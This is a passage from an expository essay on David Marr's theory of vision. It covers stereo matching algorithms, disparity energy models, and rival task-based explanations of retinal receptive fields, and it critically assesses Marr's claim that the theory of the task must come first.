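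An experiment by Derek Fender and Julesz in 1967 had made cooperative networks attractive. They held the two images steady on the retinas and slowly pulled them apart. Once people had fused the images into one, they could keep them fused up to a disparity of about 2 degrees. After fusion broke, the images had to come back to within about 6 to 14 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) before people could fuse them again. This dependence on what came before, called hysteresis, is typical of cooperative networks.

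But if people can find new matches only over a fraction of a degree, yet can hold on to old ones over 2 degrees, they probably do so with a memory that stores the results of matching. Fender and Julesz had suggested this themselves. Marr later admitted that he and everyone else had looked for a cooperative algorithm "not very sensibly".

Other findings didn't fit the cooperative algorithm either. It needs no eye movements, yet people who can't move their eyes see little depth in complex stereograms. People can fuse a stereogram when one image is badly out of focus, and some can do so when one image is 15% larger than the other. This suggests that the brain compares coarse and fine versions of the images separately. Whitman Richards had found people who were blind to near disparities but not far ones, or the reverse, which favors a few broad pools over many narrow detectors. And nobody had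 shown that a cooperative algorithm worked on photographs of ordinary scenes.

### Matching from coarse to fine

The 1979 algorithm mostly avoids false targets, so it has much less need to eliminate them. A false match is more likely when the range searched contains more similar items. Blurring an image leaves fewer edges, spaced further apart, so the algorithm can search a wide range safely but measure disparity only roughly. A sharp image allows precise measurement, but only over a narrow range. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system begins with the blurred version and uses the result to choose where to search in the sharp one.

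The algorithm filters each image at four levels of blur and marks the edges in each filtered image. It then matches edges with similar orientations and the same direction of contrast (dark to light or light to dark). Let *w* be the width of the filter's central region. Marr and Poggio calculated from the statistics of filtered random images that a second edge of the same kind has less than a 5% chance of lying within *w* of the correct one. A search up to *w*/2 on either side therefore finds only the correct match at least 95% of the time.

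The search can extend to *w* on either side with a little more work. A false target then appears in up to half of cases, but it nearly always lies on the opposite side of zero disparity from the correct match. The algorithm can choose between "nearer" and "farther" by following neighboring edges that have only one candidate. It can also detect when the surface lies outside the search range, because about 30% of edges then have no candidate, whereas nearly every edge has one when the surface is within range.

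Marr and Poggio estimated *w* at the center of gaze to be about 3 minutes of arc for the finest filters and 12 for the coarsest. Suppose an object has a disparity of 10 minutes. The finest filters can't measure a disparity that large, but the coarsest can, to within about 40 seconds of arc. The eyes then turn inward or outward by the measured amount. This movement, called vergence, can be accurate to about 2 minutes, which brings the object within the 3-minute range of the finest filters. These refine the measurement to about 10 seconds. Each result is stored while the eyes move on, in a memory Marr called the 2½-D sketch, which maps the depth and orientation of visible surfaces.

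This explains why people take longer to see some stereograms than others. A spiral staircase and a pair of flat planes may cover the same range of disparities, but people see the staircase sooner. Its depth changes gradually, so each match guides the eyes to the next one. Nothing guides them from one flat plane to the other, and Marr and Poggio suggested that the eyes then search more or less at random.

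Eric Grimson, a colleague at MIT, programmed a version of the algorithm. On a random-dot stereogram with a density of 50%, it mismatched fewer than 0.1% of points, all at the borders of the hidden square. It also worked on natural images.

Marr and Poggio published a list of predictions and gave three stars to those that would disprove the theory if false. Several three-star predictions concern how large a disparity people can fuse without moving their eyes. The theory predicts a maximum of about 12 minutes of arc at the center of gaze, and earlier experiments with small flashed lines had found 10 to 14. The fit is impressive because the estimate of *w* came from experiments on detecting patterns, not depth.

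None of the predictions about neurons received three stars. Marr and Poggio explained that a process can have several implementations, so these predictions were guidelines for research rather than necessary consequences of the theory. That weakens Marr's claim to have followed the problem down to the neurons. Multiple realizability lets a theorist ignore hardware, but it also makes the hardware hard to predict from the theory.

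### How far the two algorithms share a computation

Marr used the two algorithms to show that one computational theory allows more than one procedure. Both rely on uniqueness and continuity. The coarse-to-fine algorithm uses continuity when it resolves an ambiguous match using neighboring matches, and when it relies on a coarse match to bring the fine filters into range across the surrounding area. It uses uniqueness when it accepts the only candidate match without further checks.

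Yet the algorithms don't always produce the same output. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image has two possible partners in the other. People see two planes, one behind the other, as if each dot had both partners. Marr and Poggio designed the cooperative network to eliminate such double matches. The coarse-to-fine algorithm allows them, because each dot in the image with more dots has only one possible partner. If a computation is a mathematical function from images to disparities, the two algorithms perform different computations. They perform the same computation only in the looser sense that they carry out the same task and rely on the same facts about surfaces.

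Braddick's result also bears on uniqueness itself. A point on a surface has only one position, but two markings at different depths can lie along one eye's line of sight, so that eye sees one item where the other sees two. Marr allowed for this as a rare exception. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* describes uniqueness as perhaps the most influential constraint in models of stereo vision, and says it is surprising that researchers have accepted Marr and Poggio's interpretation as the only one. It also warns against keeping an elegant computational solution when human performance differs from it.

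Human vision also turned out to involve some cooperation. Julesz and Jih-Jie Chang built stereograms whose central region allowed several matches, and found that a few unambiguous dots, even at the border, could bias the whole region toward one match. Marr took this as evidence that some matches spread from neighbor to neighbor, as in the algorithm he had abandoned.

### Cells that respond to false matches

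Physiologists have since learned much more about how the brain begins to measure disparity. In primates, the first area with cells that receive input from both eyes is the primary visual cortex, or V1, and many of its cells respond best to a particular disparity. The most influential account of them is the disparity energy model, which Izumi Ohzawa, Gregory DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman proposed in 1990. In simplified form, a cell filters a patch of each eye's image, adds the two results, *L* and *R*, and squares the sum:

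(L + R)² = L² + R² + 2LR

The cell's preferred disparity depends on how its receptive field in one eye differs from its receptive field in the other. If the patches match at that disparity, so that *L* and *R* are both 3, the response is 36. If they are unrelated, the term 2LR averages zero and the response averages about 18. Complex cells combine several such units, so their response depends less on exactly where the pattern falls. Martins, Rodrigues and du Buf (2015), in *Luminance, Colour, Viewpoint and Border Enhanced Disparity Energy Model*, point out that the model determines a cell's preferred disparity from explicit parameters, such as receptive field positions, which the brain cannot look up. They therefore trained a population of model cells to decode disparity from responses alone.

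A stereogram with the contrast of one image reversed shows how far such cells are from Marr's idea of matching. Every black dot now has a white partner, so the rule of compatibility allows no correct matches, and people generally see no coherent depth in dense patterns of this kind. In the model, *R* changes sign, and the response at the cell's best disparity falls from 36 to 0, making it the weakest response instead of the strongest. Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker reported in 1997 that many V1 cells in monkeys still signal disparity in these images despite the lack of correct matches, and that their responses invert as the model predicts, though less strongly.

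Marr rejected methods that correlate the brightness of the two images, on the grounds that a brightness value doesn't identify a point on a surface. But the term 2LR is a kind of correlation, and according to *A Single Mechanism Can Account for Human Perception of Depth* (Henriksen, Cumming and Read, 2016), researchers generally think the brain's solution begins with one. V1 cells correlate filtered patches rather than single points, and later processing may remove the errors, so Marr could still be right that correlation is not a complete solution, but his theory gave no reason to expect it as the first step.

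Simple additions to the energy model may explain more of perception than researchers had thought. In a half-matched stereogram, half of the dots have partners of the same contrast and half have partners of the opposite contrast. The average correlation is zero, so the energy model gives no signal, yet experiments by Takahiro Doi and colleagues suggested that people see depth. Some researchers therefore proposed a second process that finds true matches. Henriksen and colleagues showed that this process may be unnecessary, because passing the model cell's output through one further nonlinear step was enough to recover the disparity.

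Glennerster (2007), in *Marr's vision*, considers it too simple to identify V1 with the initial state of the cooperative network, with all its false targets, and later visual areas with the cleaned-up final state. Receptive fields become larger in later areas, so people probably rely on V1 for the finest judgments of depth. False targets also persist in at least some of the areas that might contain the final state, and Glennerster suggests that the brain may not need to suppress them. A store like the 2½-D sketch could help select which V1 cells to consult for a given task, such as threading a needle. But this store would have to stay constant while V1 activity changes with every eye movement, and Marr did not make clear what coordinates it would use. *Stereo Vision, Models of*, a review of the field, also describes how and where the brain turns disparity into perceived depth as largely unknown.

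Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, go further and question whether finding correct matches is the right problem. They optimized a neural network to extract depth from natural images and studied how it did so. The network used similarities between the two images as evidence for a depth, but it also used dissimilarities as evidence against other depths. For example, a unit that responds when the left patch is light and the right patch is dark helps to rule out the depth at which those patches would belong to the same surface. On this view, mismatches are useful information in ordinary scenes, so V1 responses to contrast-reversed images are not failed attempts at matching.

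Goncalves and Welchman's result does not contradict Marr and Poggio's two facts about matter. It even depends on the idea behind compatibility, since a mismatch is evidence against a depth only if one surface usually looks similar to both eyes. But it challenges the step from those facts to the instruction to find the correct matches and discard the rest. Marr had treated matching as part of the task of recovering depth, but in Rumana's terms it now looks like one solution to that task. Recordings from V1, and not just further thought about surfaces, made the alternative plausible. Still, the recordings would have meant less without the theory, because the idea of a false match made contrast-reversed stereograms an interesting test.

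Even recovering depth may be too narrow a description of the task. Grimson (1993), in *Why Stereo Vision is Not Always About 3D Reconstruction*, argued that what a stereo algorithm should compute depends on how the rest of the system will use its output. Computing accurate distances requires precise knowledge of the cameras' positions and optics, which is often hard to obtain and maintain. To recognize an object, a system may only need to separate it from its background, which it can do without knowing how far away either is.

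## Retinal receptive fields: explaining a circuit by its task

Marr's main neural example is the shape of a ganglion cell's receptive field. The cells once called blob detectors come in two kinds. On-center cells fire more when light falls on the center of the field and less when it falls on the surrounding ring, and off-center cells do the reverse. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr accepts that the retina's wiring can explain how such a cell behaves, but denies that it can explain why the field is circular or why its two regions have the shapes they do. He says that explaining these features requires a little knowledge of differential operators, band-pass channels and the uncertainty principle.

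In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) explained retinal receptive fields by the task of detecting edges. Two years later, another group derived similar receptive fields from a different task.

### Finding edges at several scales

Marr and Hildreth held that early vision produces a description of the image that later stages can use to work out the reflectance, lighting and position of surfaces. The useful parts of the image for this are where brightness changes. These changes occur at many scales, from the grain of a tabletop to the soft shadow of a lamp, and no single filter suits them all. Marr and Hildreth therefore proposed blurring several copies of the image by different amounts and finding the changes in each copy separately.

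They wanted the blur to keep only a narrow range of spatial frequencies (the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle). They also wanted it to average only nearby points, because the things that change brightness, such as creases, scratches and shadow borders, are in definite places. These requirements conflict. The product of a filter's spread in space and its spread in frequency has a fixed minimum, by the theorem behind the uncertainty principle in physics, and only the Gaussian, or bell curve, reaches it. A Gaussian of width σ in space has width 1/σ in frequency, so halving one width doubles the other.

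The next step is to find where the blurred brightness changes fastest. Suppose brightness along a row of points jumps from 10 to 50. A rough substitute for a Gaussian blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor. The second difference, a discrete version of the second derivative, is the sum of a value's two neighbors minus twice the value.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
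| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The second difference changes sign between positions 4 and 5, where the blurred brightness rises fastest. Marr and Hildreth call such a place a zero-crossing. Doubling the height of the step would double the second differences without moving the zero-crossing. Evenly lit stretches have a second difference of zero, however bright they are.

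In a two-dimensional image, the second derivative depends on the direction in which one takes it. Filtering in several directions would work but requires more computation. The Laplacian, written ∇², adds the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions, and it is the only second-order differential operator that favors no direction. It finds the same zero-crossings as long as brightness along the edge is constant or changes at a steady rate. Blurring an image and then taking the Laplacian is equivalent to applying one filter:

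∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) e^(−r²/2σ²)

Here *r* is the distance from the filter's center. With σ = 1, the filter's value is about −0.32 at the center, 0 at a distance of 1.41, and +0.04 at a distance of 2. So the filter consists of a disk and a ring of opposite signs, whose effects cancel exactly under uniform light. It is circular because the Laplacian does not depend on direction. The formula as written describes an off-center field, and reversing its sign gives an on-center one.

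### From the formula to the cells

By 1966, physiologists had described ganglion cell receptive fields as the difference of two Gaussians, a narrow one for the center minus a broad one for the surround. Marr and Hildreth showed that such a difference approaches the shape of ∇²G as the two widths become equal. But the filter hardly responds to anything if the widths are too similar, because the Gaussians nearly cancel, and it passes too wide a range of frequencies if they are too different. Marr and Hildreth calculated that the best compromise is a surround about 1.6 times as wide as the center. Hugh Wilson and James Bergen had estimated a similar ratio, 1.75, for two of the channels in human vision, but they based it on experiments on perception, not recordings of ganglion cells.

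Marr and Hildreth attributed the filtering to X cells, a class of ganglion cells that respond steadily and roughly linearly. Because a cell cannot fire at a negative rate, on-center cells would carry one sign of the output and off-center cells the other. In the table, off-center cells would fire at positions 3 and 4, and on-center cells at 5 and 6. When an on-center and an off-center cell are active side by side, a zero-crossing lies between them. Marr and Hildreth proposed that some simple cells in the visual cortex detect such pairs, and that these cells prefer a particular orientation because they combine a row of pairs. On this account the retina does not find edges itself, so the explanation of its receptive fields depends partly on a hypothesis about the cortex.

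A zero-crossing is also not enough by itself to identify an edge. Since the physical causes of brightness changes are localized, an edge should usually produce zero-crossings at the same place in copies of the image with neighboring amounts of blur. Marr and Hildreth therefore took this agreement as evidence of a single physical cause. When Harmon and Julesz removed the middle spatial frequencies from a picture of Abraham Lincoln made of coarse square blocks, people saw Lincoln behind a visible grid. On Marr and Hildreth's theory, this happens because the fine and coarse zero-crossings no longer agree, so the visual system treats them as two different things.

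The proof that the Gaussian is optimal applies only to the blur; the complete filter, ∇²G, does not reach the minimum spread. The best filter also depends on what one chooses to optimize. When Canny asked for reliable detection, accurate location and a single response to each edge, he arrived at something close to the first derivative of a Gaussian. So Marr and Hildreth gave a good reason for using a center-surround filter to find edges, but they did not show that finding edges requires one.

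### The same receptive field from a different task

In humans, the eye has roughly a hundred million receptors but the optic nerve has only about one million fibers, which Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii (2012) describe as a communication bottleneck. Each fiber can also signal only a limited number of distinguishable levels, and later stages add noise. Barlow, whose first dogma Marr rejected, suggested in 1961 that sensory systems cope with such limits by removing redundancy. Images are highly redundant because neighboring points usually have similar brightness.

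Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982), in *Predictive Coding*, proposed that the surround of a receptive field predicts the signal at the center by taking a weighted average of the signals from neighboring receptors. The cell then transmits only the difference between the actual signal and this prediction. In the table, the blurred values range from 10 to 50, and predicting each value from the average of its two neighbors leaves errors between −5 and 5. A cell with 20 distinguishable levels would have to space them about 2 units apart to transmit the values, but could space them about half a unit apart to transmit the errors. Transmitting the errors could therefore preserve finer differences despite noise added later.

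In lecture slides, Meister (2004) writes the simplest version of this scheme as

response = I₀ − ½(I₋₁ + I₊₁)

where I₀ is the brightness at the center and the other two terms are its neighbors. This is exactly −½ times the second difference that Marr and Hildreth would use. Edges stand out in the result because neighbors predict brightness poorly there, even though the purpose of the subtraction is not to find edges.

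Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, derived the receptive field from the statistics of natural images. In such images, power falls roughly as 1/*f*², where *f* is spatial frequency, so broad variations in brightness are much stronger than fine detail. If a filter is to remove the correlations between points, its output must have equal power at every frequency, a condition called whitening. Let K(*f*) be the filter's gain, the factor by which it multiplies each frequency. Then

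K(f)² × 1/f² = constant, so K(f) ∝ f

Such a filter suppresses broad variations and amplifies fine detail.

Whitening the whole input would be a mistake, because some of it is noise. Light arrives as individual photons, and the resulting random variation has about the same power at all frequencies. Suppose the noise has a power of 1 at every frequency, while the signal has a power of 100 at one cycle per degree, 1 at ten, and 0.25 at twenty. Whitening would strongly amplify the input at twenty cycles per degree, where the noise is four times as powerful as the signal. The gain should therefore rise with frequency only up to a point and then fall. A spatial filter with this kind of gain can have a center and an opposing surround.

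### Predictions in dim light

Marr and Hildreth derived their filter without considering noise or the overall light level, but both matter in the efficient-coding theory. If the light becomes 100 times dimmer, signal power falls by a factor of 10,000 but photon noise power by only 100. In the example, signal and noise are then equal at one cycle per degree instead of ten. Subtracting neighbors would mostly remove signal and keep noise, so a cell does better to average light over a wide area. The surround should therefore weaken and eventually disappear as the light dims.

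Srinivasan and his coauthors predicted that the surround would become weaker and more diffuse in dim light, and they demonstrated this in the first interneurons of the fly's compound eye. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, shows a similar change in measurements from cats and macaques. In bright light, sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. In dim light, it is highest at the lowest frequencies, as one would expect if the surround no longer cancels broad variations.

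Atick also compared the theory with measurements of human contrast sensitivity over a wide range of light levels. He had to set several constants, but he kept them the same at every light level, and the resulting curves fit well. However, these measurements reflect everything between the eye and the person's response. Atick acknowledges that the theory describes the ganglion cells as a group, and that its predicted changes with light level match human perception better than they match single cells.

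Using more blur in dim light would not let the edge theory explain why the surround disappears. More blur makes sense because noise hides fine edges first, but a broader ∇²G still has a surround that exactly cancels its center. The edge theorist would have to add an account of noise, which would then explain much of the receptive field's shape.

The two theories also make different predictions for broad patterns in bright light. At low frequencies, the response of ∇²G rises as *f*², so doubling the frequency should quadruple the response. Whitening predicts that the response should only double, and Atick reports that measured sensitivity does rise in proportion to *f*. This test is less decisive than the one in dim light, because Marr and Hildreth proposed filters of several sizes, whose combined response could rise less steeply than that of any one filter.

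Marr and Hildreth acknowledged that the center and surround of real X cells do not quite cancel, so the cells respond to uniform light, and more strongly as it gets brighter. A ∇²G filter would not respond to uniform light at all. Efficient coding can accommodate the response, because the power of natural images does not rise without limit as spatial frequency falls, so a whitening filter may still pass some uniform light.

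Atick's approach also extends to color. The most common red-green cells in primates receive red input in the center and opposing green input in the surround, or the reverse. In goldfish, some cells receive opposing red and green input at every point in the field. Atick traces this difference to the red and green cones, whose peak sensitivities are about 30 nanometers apart in the macaque and 90 in the goldfish. The primate signals are therefore more alike, so a cell has to average the weak difference between them over a larger area to separate it from noise. The edge theory, which deals with black-and-white images, has no comparable explanation.

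### Efficient coding is not a complete explanation either

Whitening, like Marr's rules for the cash register, fails to single out one answer. In a version of the derivation taught at the University of Edinburgh, the requirement to remove correlations fixes only how strongly a filter passes each frequency. It doesn't fix how the filter shifts the frequencies relative to one another in space, so filters with very different shapes can whiten an image equally well. To get a compact center with a surround, one has to add another constraint, such as requiring each cell to draw on nearby receptors.

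Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties …?*, reached a similar conclusion from simulations. They separated two ideas that earlier work had treated as one, that the retina removes correlations between cells and that it adjusts cells with receptive fields of different sizes to respond equally strongly, on average, to natural scenes. Neither idea was sufficient to produce the center-surround structure, so they suggested adding a third constraint that minimizes wiring.

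Recordings show that the retina doesn't remove all the correlations. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) analyzes the responses of 152 salamander ganglion cells to a seven-minute film of leaves and branches moving in the wind. The responses were less correlated than the film, but significant correlations remained. This counts against perfect whitening, but less against Atick and Redlich, who expected noise to limit how far whitening should go.

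A bottleneck can also produce center-surround fields when the task is neither edge detection nor faithful transmission. In 2019, Jack Lindsey, Samuel Ocko, Surya Ganguli and Stéphane Deny trained artificial neural networks only to recognize objects. The early layers represented the retina and the later ones the visual cortex. When the researchers allowed only a few kinds of filter at the model retina's output, those filters developed centers and surrounds, and filters for oriented lines appeared in the next layer. When they removed this restriction, oriented filters appeared in the model retina. The experiment suggests that the narrow optic nerve may do more to explain the receptive fields than the exact task does.

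### Many kinds of ganglion cell

Both theories are mainly about cells that respond roughly linearly to patterns of light. According to Atick, such cells make up about 80% of the ganglion cells in monkeys. But the retina contains many other types of ganglion cell, and no single filter describes them all. Researchers now distinguish more than forty types in the mouse, including cells that respond to one direction of movement and cells that measure overall brightness and help set the body's daily rhythm.

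Marr wrote that the rabbit's retina is "full of special gadgets", including an apparent hawk detector, and he thought that different animals need different representations. Lindsey and his coauthors' experiments with neural networks suggest one possible reason that retinas differ between species. When they gave the model cortex fewer layers, the model retina became less linear and extracted more specialized features. An animal with a small brain may similarly benefit from doing more visual processing in the eye.

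The variety of cells makes it harder to accept the conclusion of Srinivasan and his coauthors that early vision mainly serves to protect the image from noise, not to extract features. That may be true of X cells but false of a cell that responds only to movement in one direction. A circuit can also do both. Johnston, Seibel and colleagues (2019) describe a retinal circuit in which signals for different orientations converge on a ganglion cell and produce a predictive code. The circuit removes redundant information about features that earlier cells have extracted.

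### Two theories of the task for one circuit

The center-surround field in daylight is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible theories. A researcher who knew only its shape could explain it as a step toward finding edges or as a way to make good use of a limited channel. Both explanations would seem complete and have correct mathematics. Rival Bayesian theories of a single behavior raise the same problem.

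The theories conflict only as explanations of why the receptive field has its shape. The retina's output can be useful for finding edges even if edges had nothing to do with how the field evolved. Laughlin (1989), in *The role of sensory adaptation in the retina*, describes a similar case in insects, where adjustments that make the best use of receptors and neurons also keep the response to a surface nearly constant as the light changes. He calls this killing "two birds with one stone". Showing that a circuit's output is useful for a task therefore does not establish that the circuit evolved for that task.

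The case supports Marr's view that wiring alone does not explain the receptive field. Everyone who has tried to explain its shape has appealed to something the retina accomplishes, citing shadows, photons and the statistics of natural scenes. But Marr was wrong that understanding the shape requires the theory of differential operators, since Atick and Redlich explained much of it without appealing to edge detection. Their explanation is better for X cells because it also covers dim light.

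The explanation also relies on the number of nerve fibers, the range of their signals and the noise they add. Marr would have assigned these facts to the implementational level, but here they help explain why the computation is appropriate.

Data from the circuit also gave a reason to prefer one theory of the task over another. Some of those data predated both theories. Atick took his curves for the cat from a 1966 paper by Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson, which Marr and Hildreth had cited as evidence that a ganglion cell's receptive field is a difference of two Gaussians.

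## The argument that the theory of the task must come first

Marr's texts support three readings of his claim that the theory of the task must come first, and whether the retina counts for or against the claim depends on the reading. He also described a class of problems to which the claim may not apply.

### The argument in steps

Marr never set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from works of 1976, 1977 and 1982, it goes like this:

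1. Perception is information processing. It starts with an array of light intensities and ends with a description that is useful to the viewer.
2. The structure of the computations behind perception depends more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it.
3. Several algorithms can carry out the same computation, and the choice among them usually depends on the hardware.
4. Physiology and psychophysics describe the behavior of cells and people but do not explain it.
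5. To explain what a group of neurons does, one has to say what it computes and why that computation suits the problem.
6. Therefore nobody can understand the function of the neurons without a theory of the problem.

The first four steps of the argument appear in Marr's 1976 working paper, and the last two come from *The Philosophy and the Approach*. Marr and Poggio (1976) put the second step more strongly in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, where they held that the problem generally determines the nature of the computation. Marr (1977) restated the third step in *Artificial Intelligence*.

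The argument depends mainly on its fifth step. If explaining neurons means saying what they compute and why, the conclusion follows almost immediately. But physiologists often want to know something else. In the *Vision* chapter *In Defense of the Approach*, which contains his imaginary dialogue, Marr grants that a retinal physiologist wants to know exactly how the retina computes its output, and that a receptor chemist would hardly consider edge filters relevant. He adds that a full account must eventually satisfy all of them. So the argument shows at most that one kind of explanation requires a theory of the task.

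The third step, multiple realizability, implies that someone who knows the computation can't deduce the circuit, but Marr needs to show that knowing the circuit isn't enough to deduce the computation. Many different machines add, but someone can still open one of them and discover that it adds. Underdetermination, in which one circuit is consistent with more than one computation, supports Marr better. Shagrir's gate computes OR or AND depending on what an engineer connects it to, and the center-surround receptive field fits two theories of the task.

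The second step is about what determines a computation, not how to discover it. A footprint's shape depends more on the shoe than on the mud, but a detective still learns about the shoe by studying the footprint.

### Three readings of "first"

| Reading | Passages that support it |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation: nobody can explain anything in a circuit without a theory of the task. | *The Philosophy and the Approach*: without an analysis of the task there is "no real understanding" of what the neurons are for, and understanding perception from neurons alone "just cannot be done". |
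| Order of research: investigators should begin with the task. | Marr in 1976: the "first task of a theory of vision" is to examine the top level. Marr in 1977: first find problems that we can solve well, then solve them, then examine human performance. |
| Importance: the computational level matters most. | Marr in 1976: the top level is the most neglected and "also the most important". |

A theory of the task could come first in explanation, in the order of research, or in importance, and each of these claims can be true when the others are false. A mechanic who has never seen a cash register might take one apart, notice that a full turn of one wheel moves the next by one notch, and work out that the machine adds. Her explanation of the wheels mentions addition, but her research began with the wheels. A repairer who already knows that the register adds begins with the task but cares most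 about which wheel has broken. The shop's owner may care only about what the register computes, even if opening it is the fastest way to find out.

Marr moves between the readings without comment. In *Vision* he writes that one is likely to understand an algorithm "more readily" by studying the problem than by studying the mechanism, which allows that studying the mechanism might also succeed. But in the next paragraph, with the comparison to feathers, he rules that out. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, observes that Marr often justified work on the top level as a step toward the algorithm, which fits the reading about the order of research.

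Taken literally, the explanatory reading is too strong, because Marr himself explained afterimages mainly by the physical mechanism of the eye. He can only have meant it to apply to facts about what a circuit is for.

### Feathers and aerodynamics

Marr's history of flight has three stages. Speculating about the fine structure of feathers explains nothing. People then built imitation wings and flapped them, which didn't work either. The real advance came when they understood that an airfoil, a surface shaped like a wing, produces lift in accordance with Bernoulli's equation. At a given height in a smoothly flowing fluid of density ρ, pressure *p* and speed *v* are related by

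p + ½ρv² = constant

so the pressure is lower where the air moves faster. If air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter passes over a wing at 70 meters per second and under it at 60, the difference in pressure is ½ × 1.2 × (70² − 60²), or 780 newtons per square meter. Each square meter of wing can support roughly the weight of an adult. The calculation works for metal and for feathers, and Marr says this is why a bird resembles a Boeing 747.

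Marr's comparison with bird flight is a good argument against studying only the parts. But he adds that a gnat flies differently from a bird, staying up by "treading air" in turbulence. The gnat and the bird have the same task, so the theory of airfoils covers only one solution to it. Marr could reply that a computational theory includes the logic of the strategy as well as the goal. But then we would have to look at the animal to find out which theory applies to it.

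The example of bird flight doesn't support starting with theory either. Before he flew gliders in the 1890s, Otto Lilienthal measured the lift of curved surfaces like those of birds' wings, and he called his book on the subject *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Marr himself says that there are no rules for finding the right theory and that it is natural to get it wrong at first.

### Thermodynamics before particles

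In 1976 Marr supported his ranking of the levels with an example from physics. He wrote that thermodynamics, which deals with quantities such as temperature and pressure, was "at least historically" the first stage in the study of matter, and that descriptions of the particles usually came later. This history is roughly right, since physicists knew that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure long before most of them accepted that gases consist of molecules.

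But the molecules then explained the law. Suppose *N* molecules of mass *m* move around in a container of volume *V*. Adding up their collisions with the walls gives

pV = ⅓ N m × (average of v²)

At a constant temperature, the average squared speed of a gas's molecules stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. The higher-level description came first, and the lower-level one explained it. This supports a claim about the order of research, but the explanatory reading requires the higher level to explain the lower one.

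A gas also has no task. Physicists measured its pressure and temperature without asking what either was for. The closest counterpart in the study of the brain is careful measurement of behavior, which was originally the top level of the scheme. Poggio recalls that he and Werner Reichardt, who studied vision in flies, had distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behavior of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing behavior with computation. The example from physics therefore fits the earlier scheme better than Marr's. In *Vision* he uses a bottle of gas to make the more modest point that a complex system needs descriptions at several levels that are consistent with one another.

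### The Fourier transform on an IBM 370

A Fourier transform finds how strongly each frequency is present in a signal. For a list of *N* numbers, the result for frequency *k* is

Xₖ = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

where the sum runs over all *N* numbers. There are *N* results, each with *N* terms, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes about a million multiplications. The fast Fourier transform gets the same answer with about 5,000. It transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered entries separately, giving Eₖ and Oₖ, and combines them:

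Xₖ = Eₖ + e^(−2πik/N) Oₖ

The result half a list further on differs only in the minus sign before the second term, so the algorithm can reuse most of the work. The algorithm then splits each half in the same way, and so on. Someone who didn't know the formula would see the computer combine numbers from scattered places in memory in a puzzling order.

Marr says it is no use trying to understand the algorithm from the transistors of an IBM 370, a large computer of the 1970s, because it is "too difficult". He is surely right, but he knew what the algorithm computed and still bet that nobody could ever understand it at that level. He admitted that he could follow even the formulas for only about ten minutes at a time. So the difficulty doesn't come from lacking a theory of the task, since it remains when you have one.

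Neuroscience may lack the descriptions that connect a computation to the hardware that carries it out. In his 1976 paper, Marr pointed out that programmers use a basic instruction set, an assembler, a high-level language and a compiler to get from a computation to a pattern of currents. He expected neuroscience to develop a similar intermediate vocabulary.

The IBM 370 is also a general-purpose machine. Its wiring is the same whether it is transforming a signal or preparing a payroll, so no one could identify the task from the wiring alone. The retina's wiring is more specialized and should be more informative. A later experiment on a microprocessor supports Marr's suspicion that recording from single elements of a computer would reveal little, but it doesn't show how much a theory of the task would have helped.

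### How much one needs to know about function

McClamrock gives a better reason to think about function early. Any physical system has far more properties than anyone can study, and the most noticeable ones may be irrelevant. If investigators thought the heart was a noisemaker, they would concentrate on the resonant frequencies of its chambers and the sounds of its valves. If they thought a computer was a radio transmitter, they would study the exact frequency of its clock and the bursts of interference from its transistors, and ignore the difference between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Function can also depend on position, as with the air valve in a carburetor, which is a choke above the fuel jets and a throttle below them.

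But by McClamrock's own account, investigators need only "some sense of" what the system does. Someone who knows that the heart pumps blood will think to study its valves and the pressure in its chambers, even without a theory of circulation. Marr valued Gunther Stent's research on the mechanism by which leeches swim, where the function was also obvious from watching the animal. He objected only that such results would not teach us how we see.

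Marr would say that a rough idea of function isn't enough for vision. The faulty stereo networks give him some support, since their designers knew that the task was to match two images and still got the networks wrong. This suggests that different stages of research require different amounts of theory. A rough idea of function is enough to choose what to measure, but explaining why cells inhibit each other along one line and not another requires a precise theory. By that stage, a good deal of circuit data may be available to help formulate it.

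### Problems that may have no compact theory

Marr thought that some problems might not have a precise theory. In 1977 he distinguished two types of theory. A problem has a Type 1 theory if one can say what to compute and why, and then look for algorithms separately. The Fourier transform is a clear example. Such a theory has to be established only once. A Type 2 theory describes a solution that consists of many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", so any shorter description leaves out something essential.

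Marr's leading candidate for a Type 2 theory was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Many forces act on the chain as it "flaps and flails" in the surrounding fluid. Only a few interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and different ones matter at different times. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage. In 1977, Marr thought the most promising work was a detailed simulation by Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel, which let all the modeled influences act until the chain settled.

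Marr regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum. Physics is often modular, so one can usually calculate electrical forces without considering gravity. Protein folding lies toward the other end because several influences of roughly equal importance act at once.

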